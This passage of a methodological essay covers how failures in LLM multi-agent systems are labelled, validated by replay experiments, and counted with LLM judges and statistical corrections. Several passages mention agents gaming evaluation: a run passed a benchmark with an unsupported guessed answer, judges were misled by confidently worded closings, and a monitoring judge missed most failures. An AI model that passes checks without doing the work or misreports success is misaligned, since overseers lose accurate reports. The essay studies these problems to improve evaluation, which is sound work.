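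Some respondents were also not fully independent, because Shah and colleagues invited leading contributors from the repositories they had studied.

The survey reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which is easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha measures whether people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly, so the figure doesn't show that respondents agreed with one another. With 34 items, an average correlation of only about 0.23 between items is enough to produce a value of 0.91.

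A stricter survey would include plausible fault types that never occurred in the data, to test whether respondents rated them lower than the real ones. It could also have respondents choose labels for real bug reports.

### Labels that occur together

If two labels always occur together, they may be two names for one failure. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's components to search rankings, phrases the discriminant validity question as "What else is the measurement capturing?"

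For two yes/no labels, A and B, the usual correlation is

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the shares of transcripts with each label and p_AB is the share with both. Cemri and colleagues report correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's three groups and conclude that the groups capture distinct aspects of failure. The correlation between single labels reaches 0.63. If each of two labels occurs in 30% of transcripts, a correlation of 0.63 means that 74% of the transcripts with one also have the other. At 0.17 it would be 42%, and for unrelated labels 30%.

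Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that an automated coder may confuse labels with similar symptoms. The low correlations between groups don't rule this out, because the coder could confuse labels within the same group.

A low correlation also does not prove that two labels have distinct causes. When one label is much rarer than the other, the correlation cannot be high. For example, if label A occurs in 20% of transcripts and label B occurs in 2%, the correlation is only 0.29 even when B never occurs without A.

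A single cause can even produce a negative correlation between two labels. Suppose 40% of runs lose part of the conversation. In half of those the agent repeats finished work, and in the other half it skips a check. Each label then occurs in 20% of runs, the two never occur together, and their correlation is −0.25. A developer who treated them as separate problems would look for two faults when there is only one. The correlation also falls when coders are unsure which of two labels fits an event and choose only one.

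High correlations can mislead too, particularly when the data combine several systems. Cemri and colleagues publish label counts for 400 runs, 100 for each of the four pairings of two language models with two agent systems.

| Model and system | Disobeys task specification | Task derailment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev | 35 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MetaGPT | 12 | 0 |
| CodeLlama, ChatDev | 76 | 76 |
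| CodeLlama, MetaGPT | 94 | 57 |

Even if the two labels were unrelated within each row, their correlation across all 400 runs would be 0.39, because CodeLlama does badly on both. That is higher than any correlation between MAST's groups. A team should therefore calculate correlations separately for each model and system, and read the transcripts where only one of the labels occurs.

Measuring the same failure in a second way also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate if they measure the same ability, and that the correlations should also distinguish one ability from another. Likewise, a coder's marks for "false success" should match a check of the database better than the same coder's marks for "skipped verification". If they don't, the coder may be recording one general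 impression of the run under two labels.

### Labels and outcomes

A label for a serious failure should be more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the LLM judge which runs had succeeded, so that the outcome could not sway its labels.

The published percentages fit 30 runs of each system, with 22 successes and 38 failures overall. Successful runs averaged about 1.0 label and failed runs about 1.3. Cemri and colleagues single out two labels, "unaware of termination conditions" and "information withholding", as probable critical bugs because they appear almost exclusively in failed runs. But the percentages correspond to only four uses of the first label and two of the second, too few to conclude that either failure is fatal. If the judge had assigned these labels to the 60 runs at random, all four uses of the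 first would have fallen on failed runs 15% of the time, and both uses of the second 40% of the time.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports much larger gaps between failed and successful runs for the incorrect verification label. It appears in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, compared with 83% and 43% for Kimi K2 and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap follows from the label's definition, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has verified it incorrectly, and the wrong answer is also why the run failed. The label may be accurate without explaining much about why the agent failed.

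A team can also predict a pattern in its labels and check for it. For example, harder tasks should produce more failures. With the same agent system and model, Cemri and colleagues found 2.2 labels per run on school mathematics, 2.7 on general knowledge questions and 3.1 on olympiad problems, which fits the prediction. In the paper's table, the prediction also holds for two of MAST's three groups of failures. The exception is misalignment between agents, which was most frequent on the school problems, at 1.33 per run, compared with 1.01 on the general knowledge questions and 1.21 on the olympiad problems. The paper's text contradicts this table by describing the school problems as having much less misalignment.

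### Why a root cause needs an experiment

Calling something the "root cause" of a failure means that the run would have succeeded, or would have been more likely to, if that one thing had been different. A transcript records only what did happen, so coders can be wrong about the root cause no matter how many of them agree. Two coders might both blame the failed sales import on the agent's guess that the connection had timed out, and they might agree on every similar transcript. But if the agent had no permission to change the table or the file, it would have failed even after reading the error correctly.

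Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found between symptoms and root causes do not establish causality. Some of these associations may result from how the labels are worded. They attribute 26 of 28 dependency installation errors to "dependency drift", and a coder who sees an installation fail over a package version could hardly choose another cause. Their causes are still better supported than causes inferred from a transcript, because an accepted fix comes closer to testing the cause.

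With agents, a team can run the test itself by replaying a run and intervening in it:

1. Record every response from the model and every result from a tool.
2. Restart the run and feed it the recorded results up to the suspected step, so that the history is the same.
3. Change one thing, for example by telling the agent to compare the file's columns with the table's.
4. Let the run continue live and check the outcome.
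5. Replay from the same step with no change, and again with advice that addresses a different cause.

Agents do not behave the same way every time, so each version needs several replays. Suppose the import succeeds in 14 of 20 replays with the advice about columns, in 3 of 20 with no change, and in 4 of 20 with advice to wait for the connection. The team then has good evidence that overlooking the column mattered. If the three versions had done equally well, the label would have described something that was present in the run but made no difference.

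### The SymTrace experiment

Luan and colleagues built a replay system of this kind, SymTrace, and used it on the 536 failed runs in SymFail. After each step, a judge that combined fixed rules with a language model checked for the four symptoms that SymFail uses as labels. When a step seemed suspicious enough, SymTrace restored the history before it and resumed the run with advice matched to the symptom. For repetition or stalled progress, SymTrace pointed out the repetition and requested an action that would make progress.

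| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious step, advice matched to the symptom | 1 | 20.2% |
| Random step, no symptom evidence | 1 | 3.7% |
| Last step, no symptom evidence | 1 | 1.3% |
| Full rerun | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Full rerun after the agents reflect on their failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |

Targeted repair fixed 108 runs with one attempt each, while full reruns fixed 37 with up to three attempts each. Targeted repair also did best on each of the three agent systems. Luck in resampling cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, so the symptoms evidently contain information that helps repair runs.

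But as Luan and colleagues point out, the design doesn't separate the effect of the chosen step from the effect of the repair advice. The targeted repair had both a chosen step and matched advice, while the random repair had neither. Intervening at the suspicious step might have helped whatever the advice, or the advice might have helped at almost any step.

The most informative addition for testing the labels themselves would be a condition that gives advice for the wrong symptom at the same suspicious step. If advice about an unresolved error repaired stalled runs as often as advice about stalling did, a developer could learn from the label only that something had gone wrong at that step. Giving matched and mismatched advice at both suspicious and random steps could also show how much the choice of step and the choice of advice each contributed to the repairs.

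The judge, not SymFail's human coders, produced the labels that guided the repairs. The result therefore does not show whether the fourth coder was right to add so many marks for repeated or stalled progress.

A run also counted as repaired if the benchmark's evaluator accepted its final result, whether or not the original failure had been fixed. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never obtained the weather records, but in a full rerun they answered 30%, said they were relying on general historical patterns, and passed. The same evaluator scored the targeted repairs, so some of the 108 may also have passed by accident.

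Successful runs can also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues took 54 runs that had succeeded and reran each three times. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. In a separate test, they replayed the failed runs, without any repair, from the step where coders had located the failure. The same failure came back in 81% of replays, compared with 68% of full reruns. In most cases, the replay could reuse only two or three recorded steps, so it held little of the history fixed. Sometimes the failure disappeared or was replaced by another, although nothing had been repaired. A repair experiment therefore needs unchanged replays from the suspicious step for comparison, and this one did not include them.

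The targeted repair left four in five failures unfixed, but this is only weak evidence against the labels, because a diagnosis can be right even when the advice is poor or the agent is incapable of the task.

### Other intervention tests

Cemri and colleagues changed the agent systems themselves. One of these, ChatDev, simulates a software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive and reviewer. One revision allowed only senior agents to end a conversation and told reviewers to look for edge cases. It raised the number of programming tasks completed successfully from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). A redesign that repeated the work until the chief technology officer agent accepted all the reviews raised it to 13 (40.6%).

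The main text attributes the smaller gain to giving the chief executive the final say, but the same revision also gave reviewers new instructions, which could equally explain it. When the LLM judge labelled the runs again, failures had decreased across the labels. This decrease doesn't help identify the cause, because runs that go well may get fewer failure labels of every kind. A sharper test would be to strengthen only the reviewers, after predicting that verification failures would fall much more than the others.

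How well a change prevents failures can also depend on the model. On a set of mathematics problems, using separate solver, coder and verifier agents raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.3% to 88.8%. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A root cause established by intervention therefore applies primarily to the system tested.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AEGIS, in which researchers insert errors of chosen categories into runs. Because they know the right label for each inserted error, they can measure how often coders find it and see which label coders give it. They can also see whether that error is enough to make a run fail.

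Inserted errors test the coders well but the taxonomy less well. They may be cruder than the errors agents make unprompted, and researchers can insert only the kinds of error they have already thought of. Coders who find 90% of the inserted cases of withheld information could still be wrong most of the time when they apply that label to ordinary runs, if such cases are rare and other failures look similar.

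### Whether the labels suit the decision

Even when labels are valid, fixing the most frequent failure first can be a mistake. Step repetition is the most common label in MAST's dataset, at 15.7% of all labels, but it was more common in Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs than in its failed ones. Incorrect verification was nearly five times as common in the failed runs as in the successful ones. Verification therefore looks like the better place to start, though only a trial can show whether improving it raises the success rate.

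Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often the agent reports a success that did not happen and whether anyone would notice in time. A label for false success can inform this decision without naming a cause, if checks of the database confirm the label.

Sometimes two teams disagree about a label because they want to measure different things. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness is. If one team counts any detour as "task derailment" and another counts only detours that waste the user's time, coding more transcripts will not resolve the difference between their figures. They have to choose the definition that fits the decision the figures will inform.

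Using a label as a target can also change what it measures. Suppose a team codes "failed to ask for clarification" by whether the agent asked the user a question, and then rewards agents for a low count. The agents may learn to ask a question in every run, even when they don't need to. The count would then fall to zero and coders would agree perfectly, but the agents would understand users no better. Before a team makes a label a target, it should check in a small trial that the outcome it cares about improves as the count falls.

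## Using a language model as the coder

People read too slowly to label most collections of transcripts. Each of MAST's experts spent over 20 hours on the first 150, and the ARFT team had 800 to label, so both teams left most of the coding to an LLM judge. OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,242 transcripts in the released MAST data, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page about the data, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*. Percentages from that dataset are based on the judge's labels, so anyone who quotes them needs to know how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

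### From codebook to prompt

Unlike a human coder, a language model has no coder training rounds and no colleagues to ask, so the prompt has to contain everything it needs. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) adapted a human codebook so that GPT-4o could label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation assessed open-source projects. They tightened the definitions and added boundary cases and examples of what not to mark. Each of the six codes had its own prompt, which asked for a yes/no label and a short rationale.

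The earlier entry for "repeats a step" would need little rewriting, because its exceptions already refer to things in the transcript. A team should also ask the model for the step numbers that support each mark, so that a person can check it without reading the whole run. The ARFT judge had to give such evidence for every problem. Using a separate prompt for each label costs more, but it makes the model answer every question, just as a form with a yes/no box for each label makes people answer them all.

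Worked examples in the prompt can help too. They should not come from the transcripts that the team will use to test the judge.

### What the judge can see

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* compares the labels from two judges with human labels on 50 transcripts. One judge was a single call to Claude Opus 5 with only the transcript. The other was an agent that could open all the files from the run and execute code. Recall is the share of the human coders' marks that the judge also made, and precision is the share of the judge's marks that the human coders also made.

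| Judge | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call on the transcript | 63.5% | 70.2% | 0.53 |
| Agent with all files | 80.7% | 85.4% | 0.75 |

The paper concludes that a judge needs the files to find failures that leave no sign in the transcript. That is plausible, but the agent also had a structured rubric, nine rules drawn from earlier annotation rounds, and an automatic checker that sent weak analyses back. The comparison does not show how much each of these contributed.

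Both kappas may be somewhat high, because the experts used the same 50 transcripts to revise the taxonomy, and a language model helped decide whether the judge's findings matched theirs. The test figures imply that the agent marked about ten patterns per transcript, but the published counts for the full dataset average about 16, possibly because they include cases the judge described with qualifications.

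*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit in which language-model judges lacked evidence that labels depended on. The study changed how tools were presented to agents and used fixed rules to sort failed runs into seven categories. To check the rules, the researchers gave 150 failed runs to three language models, after removing the automatic labels and the software flags that recorded events such as a rejected call.

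The rules had assigned 45 of the 150 runs to the two categories, out of seven, that depended on those flags, but none of the three models ever chose either category. At least two models agreed on a label for 88% of the runs, leaving 18 without a majority. At least 27 of the 45 runs therefore received a majority label that contradicted the rules. On runs from the other five categories, the majority label matched the rules 77% of the time.

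Liu and colleagues call this an audit against model stand-ins and use the categories only to compare overall error patterns, which is a fair use of them. The audit gives anyone building a judge good reason to list the evidence each codebook entry relies on and check that the judge receives it. A "cannot tell" option would also help, since these models had to assign every run to a category.

### Testing on held-out transcripts

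Before relying on a judge, a team needs human-coded transcripts that it did not use to write the prompt. It can use one set to improve the prompt and another, which it opens only once, to measure how well the final prompt works.

Cemri and colleagues tested their judge on the five transcripts from the third round of human coding, then ran it on the rest of the collection. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the judge's kappa from 0.58 to 0.77. With those examples, its accuracy was 0.94, its recall 0.77 and its precision 0.83.

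Five transcripts with 14 labels give 70 decisions, so the improvement from the examples is three or four decisions. The recall and precision are consistent with the judge finding ten of 13 failures and wrongly marking two others. If so, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 50% to 92%, and each label appeared less than once on average. The test shows that the judge is far better than chance, but it is too small to show which labels the judge applies badly.

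To measure recall for one label to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 70 transcripts that contain the failure. If 5% of transcripts contain it, the team must read about 1,400 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many.

Sampling the judge's yes and no answers separately takes less work. Suppose a judge marks 132 of 2,000 transcripts as failures. People read 60 of the marked transcripts and confirm 35, then read 100 of the unmarked ones and find one missed failure. The estimated total is 77 failures among the marked transcripts (132 × 35/60) plus about 19 among the unmarked ones (1,868 × 1/100), or 96 in all (4.8%). This estimate depends heavily on the one missed failure, which accounts for about 19 of the 96. Reviewers should make their decisions before they see the judge's rationale, which could sway them.

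Reynolds's pilot showed that overall agreement can't replace recall and precision. The table breaks down the judge's results on the 54 outputs and gives the score a coder would get by always choosing the most common answer.

| Judgment | Agreement with the author | Always the commonest answer | Kappa | Less common cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
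| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risks |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |

Even the kappa of 0.79 depends on two refusals. The judge had an advantage because its prompt included the expected behaviour for each item. It also graded 18 of its own outputs.

Reynolds then repeated the test with three judges, each with and without the expected behaviour. The best of them, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, matched the author on task success 77.8% of the time. But it never used the label "partial success", so its higher score came from ignoring a distinction the evaluation needed. It found six of the seven policy violations when given the expected behaviour, but only three without it. With only 18 distinct items, that drop could be partly luck, but a team should still test its judge with the information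 the judge will have in real use.

These were small models that run on a local computer, and o1 is an older model, so better judges are now available. But the single-call ARFT judge was a much stronger model, and it still missed more than a third of what the experts had marked.

### How a judge's errors change the counts

Predicting a count requires recall, precision and specificity, which is the share of failure-free cases that the judge leaves unmarked. Cemri and colleagues report enough figures to calculate specificity.

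Let π be the share of decisions in which the failure is really present. The judge misses 0.23π. At a precision of 0.833 it makes one wrong mark for every five right ones, so its wrong marks come to 0.77π / 5 = 0.154π. Together these are the 6% of decisions that the judge got wrong:

0.23π + 0.154π = 0.06, so π ≈ 0.156.

The judge then wrongly marks the failure as present in 2.4% of all decisions. The failure is absent in 84.4% of decisions, so the judge's false positive rate is 2.4 / 84.4, or about 2.8%, and its specificity is about 0.97.

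If a failure has a true rate θ, and the judge has recall *r* and specificity *s*, the share of transcripts it marks is

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ).

The table applies this formula to MAST's judge, on the assumption that its error rates are the same for every label.

| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of its marks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 59% |
| 11% | 11% | 77% |
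| 30% | 25% | 92% |

The judge overstates the frequency of failures that occur in fewer than 11% of transcripts and understates the frequency of more common ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that any imperfect judge that does better than chance has such a threshold, which depends on the balance between its false positive and false negative rates. The judge therefore makes differences in frequency look smaller than they are. A failure that is six times as common as another appears less than four times as common.

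When failures are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the reported rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out for content moderation. At a true rate of 1%, halving the judge's misses would leave the reported rate at about 3.7%, while halving its false positives would lower it to 2.2%.

Dunivin and colleagues saw their judge's precision fall between a test set and the whole collection. On the test set of 120 emails, which had extra positive cases, the judge's F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across codes. Some codes were much rarer in the whole collection. When the researchers checked 60 of the judge's marks for each code there, they found that between 8% and about 53% were wrong, depending on the code.

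Besides rarity, another cause was that the judge often marked emails that debated whether a criterion mattered without using it to assess the project. The researchers had seen few such emails in the test set, and they tightened the rule for human coders after finding them. An agent's transcript can cause the same confusion, for example when the agent writes that it must not run the import again.

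The remedy was to prompt the model a second time with the email, the definition and its first rationale, and ask whether to keep the mark. For the worst-performing code, mentors' engagement with a project, this raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.79. The second pass covers only marked items, so it cannot recover any that the model missed the first time.

### Correcting the counts

A team that knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Solving the formula above for θ gives

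θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

For MAST's judge, *r* + *s* − 1 is about 0.74. A reported rate of 6.6% becomes (0.0656 − 0.0285) / 0.7415, or 5%, and a reported 25.1% becomes 30%.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the failure. Dividing by a small J magnifies any errors in *p*, *r* and *s*, so the corrected rates from a poor judge are too uncertain to use.

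*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, is a published example of the whole procedure. It uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from two reviewers are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (recall 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (specificity 0.968). Correcting for these error rates would change a reported rate of 10% to about 8%. The study computes a confidence interval by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and drawing new values for recall and specificity each time. The interval therefore includes the uncertainty in the model's error rates, which an interval based only on the model's labels would leave out.

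No correction can produce an estimate if the judge marks no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and found only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch, the judge reported no failures at all. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.2 and never marks a successful run as a failure. If 5% of runs fail, it will mark 1% of all runs on average. It will mark none in a batch of 50 about 60% of the time, so a report of zero failures is almost no evidence that the agents are working.

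### When error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new transcripts as on the human-coded ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the failure becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's answer depends only on whether the failure is present. If so, a team can measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new model.

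The assumption that a judge's error rates are the same across models often doesn't hold for agents. Advani's judges were easier to mislead when an agent closed confidently. Suppose models A and B both fail in 20% of runs, but the judge finds 77% of A's failures and only 60% of B's because B describes its work more smoothly. The judge marks 14.3% of B's runs as failures, and correcting this with A's error rates gives 15.4%. B then looks nearly five percentage points better than A, and readers will trust the difference because the figure is called "corrected".

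Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. The language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from an exam benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
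| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but sharing them can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

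The judge's error rate can also differ between transcripts from the same model. If people test it by coding only short or obvious cases, the measured recall will overstate the judge's recall on the long runs that make up the rest of the collection.

### Prediction-powered inference

The third method in Fiedler's comparison begins with the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People code a random sample of the transcripts, and the judge labels both that sample and the whole collection. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

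human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find a failure in 12 of 200 transcripts (6.0%). The judge marks 7.5% of the same 200 and 6.6% of all 2,000. The sample apparently has a slightly higher failure rate than the full set, so the estimate should be lower than 6.0%. With λ = 0.5, it is 6.0 + 0.5 × (6.6 − 7.5), or about 5.6%.

λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human labels in the sample. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the rate from the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such safeguard.

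The next table shows the difference when a judge with MAST's error rates labels 2,000 transcripts and people code a random 200 of them. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals from the standard formulas. They are rough at a true rate of 5%, because the 200 transcripts would contain only about ten failures.

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 6.6% ± 1.1 | 25.1% ± 1.9 |
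| Human labels alone | 5% ± 3.0 | 30% ± 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5% ± 3.8 | 30% ± 5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% ± 2.4 | 30% ± 4.2 |

The raw rates have the narrowest intervals, but neither interval contains the true rate. For the rarer failure, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone, because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to measure directly how common the failure is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found prediction-powered inference more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

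The disadvantage is that each model under evaluation needs its own human-coded sample. Lee and colleagues point out that without one, the estimate can be biased when the human-coded transcripts differ from the rest. For a comparison of two or three models, the extra reading is well worth the effort. A team that tests a new model every week may have to reuse error rates, and should then check them regularly on a fresh sample.

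### Whether a model can replace a human coder

These corrections improve counts, but a team may also want to know whether a model could replace one of its human coders. The team can't determine this from a fixed minimum accuracy, because human coders sometimes disagree with each other too.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human coder in turn. The test sets one coder aside and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining coders about as well as that person does. Because the model is cheaper, it can agree slightly less than the person and still pass. If the model passes for at least half of the coders, the test supports using it.

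That test requires the same people to code every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and take the same number of human labels for each, at least three.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one human label per item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
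4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if alpha falls by less than the allowed margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

By default, the margin allows disagreement to rise by 10%. If the human coders have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so alpha with the model included can fall as low as 0.67.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 47% when each model used its best prompt. Success depended mostly on the dataset, so a model's good result on another task is weak evidence that it can code failures. About 100 items were often enough. But if a failure occurs in 5% of transcripts, 100 transcripts contain only about five cases, so a team would need many more transcripts or a sample enriched for that failure.

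A pass means that the model codes much as the human coders do, not that the human coders are right. A model that shares their blind spots will pass easily. A model can also apply a code slightly too often and stay within the margin, so its counts still need the correction.

Agreement between a person and a model is also no substitute for agreement between people. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), one person was the main coder of 1,196 failures from GitHub, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was the second coder. Kappa between the person and the model was 0.81 for the type of failure. When a second person independently coded 150 of the failures, kappa between the two people was 0.65. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, the first figure would count as reliable and the second would be just too low for even tentative conclusions.

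The samples differ, which may explain part of the gap. The gap may also exist because software, including a language model, suggested candidate labels during the coding, which could have drawn the main coder and DeepSeek towards the same answers. Li and colleagues rightly report the two figures separately and treat the one involving DeepSeek as auxiliary.

A prompt that contains one expert's definitions and examples teaches the model that expert's reading of the codebook. High agreement with that expert then shows that the model has learned this reading, but another expert might still read the codebook differently. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated answers from GPT-5.1 disagreed about which steps caused a failure, much as the human experts did. But repeated runs of one model share its training and weaknesses, so they measure stability at most and can't replace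 additional coders.

### When the judge changes

Two judges with the same codebook can produce different breakdowns of the same failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, describes a run that ended with the agents explaining that their tools could not determine the answer. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, classified it as an empty prediction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact. A developer would look at the tools if they trusted the first label and at the model's knowledge if they trusted the second.

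The effect on totals can be just as large. The test figures for the two ARFT judges imply specificities of about 0.91 for the single call and 0.96 for the agent. If those rates held for every pattern and a failure occurred in 60% of transcripts, the single call would report it in 42% and the agent in 50%. Switching from the single call to the agent between two reports would therefore show an eight-point rise in that failure even if the systems had not changed.

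A new version of a commercial model is a new judge, even if its name stays the same. The team should record the exact version and the prompt, keep the human-coded transcripts, and run each new judge on them before using its labels. This requires no new human coding as long as the systems under evaluation have not changed. If the systems have changed, the team can still use the old transcripts to compare the two judges, but it needs a fresh human-coded sample to measure how often the new judge mislabels transcripts from the new systems.

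## Turning labels into failure rates

A team has to divide its final label counts by a denominator before anyone can compare them. Published breakdowns use three denominators: all runs, failed runs, and all the labels that coders assigned. The same count can make a failure look more or less common depending on the denominator.

### Three denominators

Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and coders use two labels, "loop" and "tool error". For model A, they label 40 runs "loop" and 40 "tool error", including 20 with both labels, so 60 runs have at least one label. For model B, they label 20 runs "loop" and 5 "tool error", including 3 with both, so 22 runs have at least one. Assume that all the labeled runs failed and no others did.

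| Loops as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Failed runs | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| All labels | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

Model B loops half as often as model A, but loops make up 80% of its labels, compared with 50% of model A's, because its tool error rate is lower by an even larger factor.

Someone choosing between the models needs the first row, which shows how likely a run is to contain a loop. The second row is useful to a developer who wants to know what to expect before reading failed transcripts. The third describes only the mix of recorded problems. Shares of labels add up to 100%, so when one label becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if those problems are no more common than before.

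In the UniACE study, Zhu and colleagues labelled only failed runs and allowed several labels per run. They divided each category's count by the model's total labels, and they explain that the result is not a proportion of failed runs. "Reasoning deficit" accounts for 71.6% of Qwen3-235B's labels and 52.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's. If Qwen's failed runs had one label each and Gemini's averaged 1.5, reasoning deficits would occur in 72% of Qwen's failed runs and 78% of Gemini's, which reverses the order.

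MAST's published percentages must be shares of labels, because they add up to 100% even though a transcript can have several labels. Cemri and colleagues present them as the prevalence of each label in 1,642 transcripts. Step repetition is 15.7% of the labels. If transcripts have 2.5 labels on average, which is within the range Cemri and colleagues found for one system, step repetition occurs in about 39% of transcripts.

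The failed-runs denominator can mislead in the same way. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate of their debates from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Consensus errors, such as agreeing too early, made up a larger share of the remaining failures but occurred less often overall. With retrieval, at most 36.4% of all debates could have failed with a consensus error. Without it, the figure was at least 37.3% if half or more of the failed debates contained one.

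### Failures in successful runs

Labelling only failed runs saves work but misses the mistakes in successful ones. In the same study, a language model coded 500 successful debates without being shown the outcome and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. A team that coded only the failures might have started by fixing reasoning errors, unaware that they were just as common in successful debates.

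To estimate a rate for all runs, a team can code a random sample of successes and weight the two groups:

rate in all runs = failure rate × rate in failed runs + success rate × rate in successful runs.

Premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. If half of all debates failed, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 71% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 46%. Counting premature consensus only when the debate failed would lower that rate to about 36% of all debates.

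Comparing error rates between successful and failed debates requires coding both groups with the same procedure, but this study used different ones. Its successful debates had more communication errors than its failed ones (34.6% against 18.4%). These were mostly minor problems that the prompt for successful debates picked up and the procedure for failed debates missed. The study therefore interprets only the large gaps.

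### Primary labels and full sets

A breakdown can also count only one primary label per failed run. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) report both a primary label and the full set in *Ask Your Advisor*. They studied systems in which a cheap model does the work and can consult a stronger one. They compared ARIA, their controller that learns when to consult, with consultation at random moments. Each method had 150 runs on a software benchmark (50 tasks, three times each), and an LLM judge applied MAST to the failed runs.

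The study gives shares of failures and some counts, from which the rates per run follow.

| Primary label | Random timing | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Verification failure, share of judged failures | 68% | 34% |
| Verification failure, share of all runs | 47% | 17% |
| Ignored advice, share of judged failures | 16% | 58% |
| Ignored advice, share of all runs | about 11% | about 30% |

Verification failures make up half as large a share of ARIA's failures, but their rate per run is almost two thirds lower because ARIA also failed less often. Ignored advice makes up a larger share, and its rate per run also nearly tripled.

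A primary label can become rarer without the failure becoming rarer. If an agent ignores advice and also skips a check, the judge has to choose one as primary, so when agents ignore advice more often, verification can be the primary label in fewer runs. The full label sets show that verification failures remained common under every method. The 17% therefore measures how often the judge considered verification the main problem, and a team that wants to know how often agents verify badly needs the full sets. Choosing the main problem is also harder than marking every problem that is present. A human check matched the judge's primary label in 35 of 40 runs overall, but in only seven of ten for ARIA.

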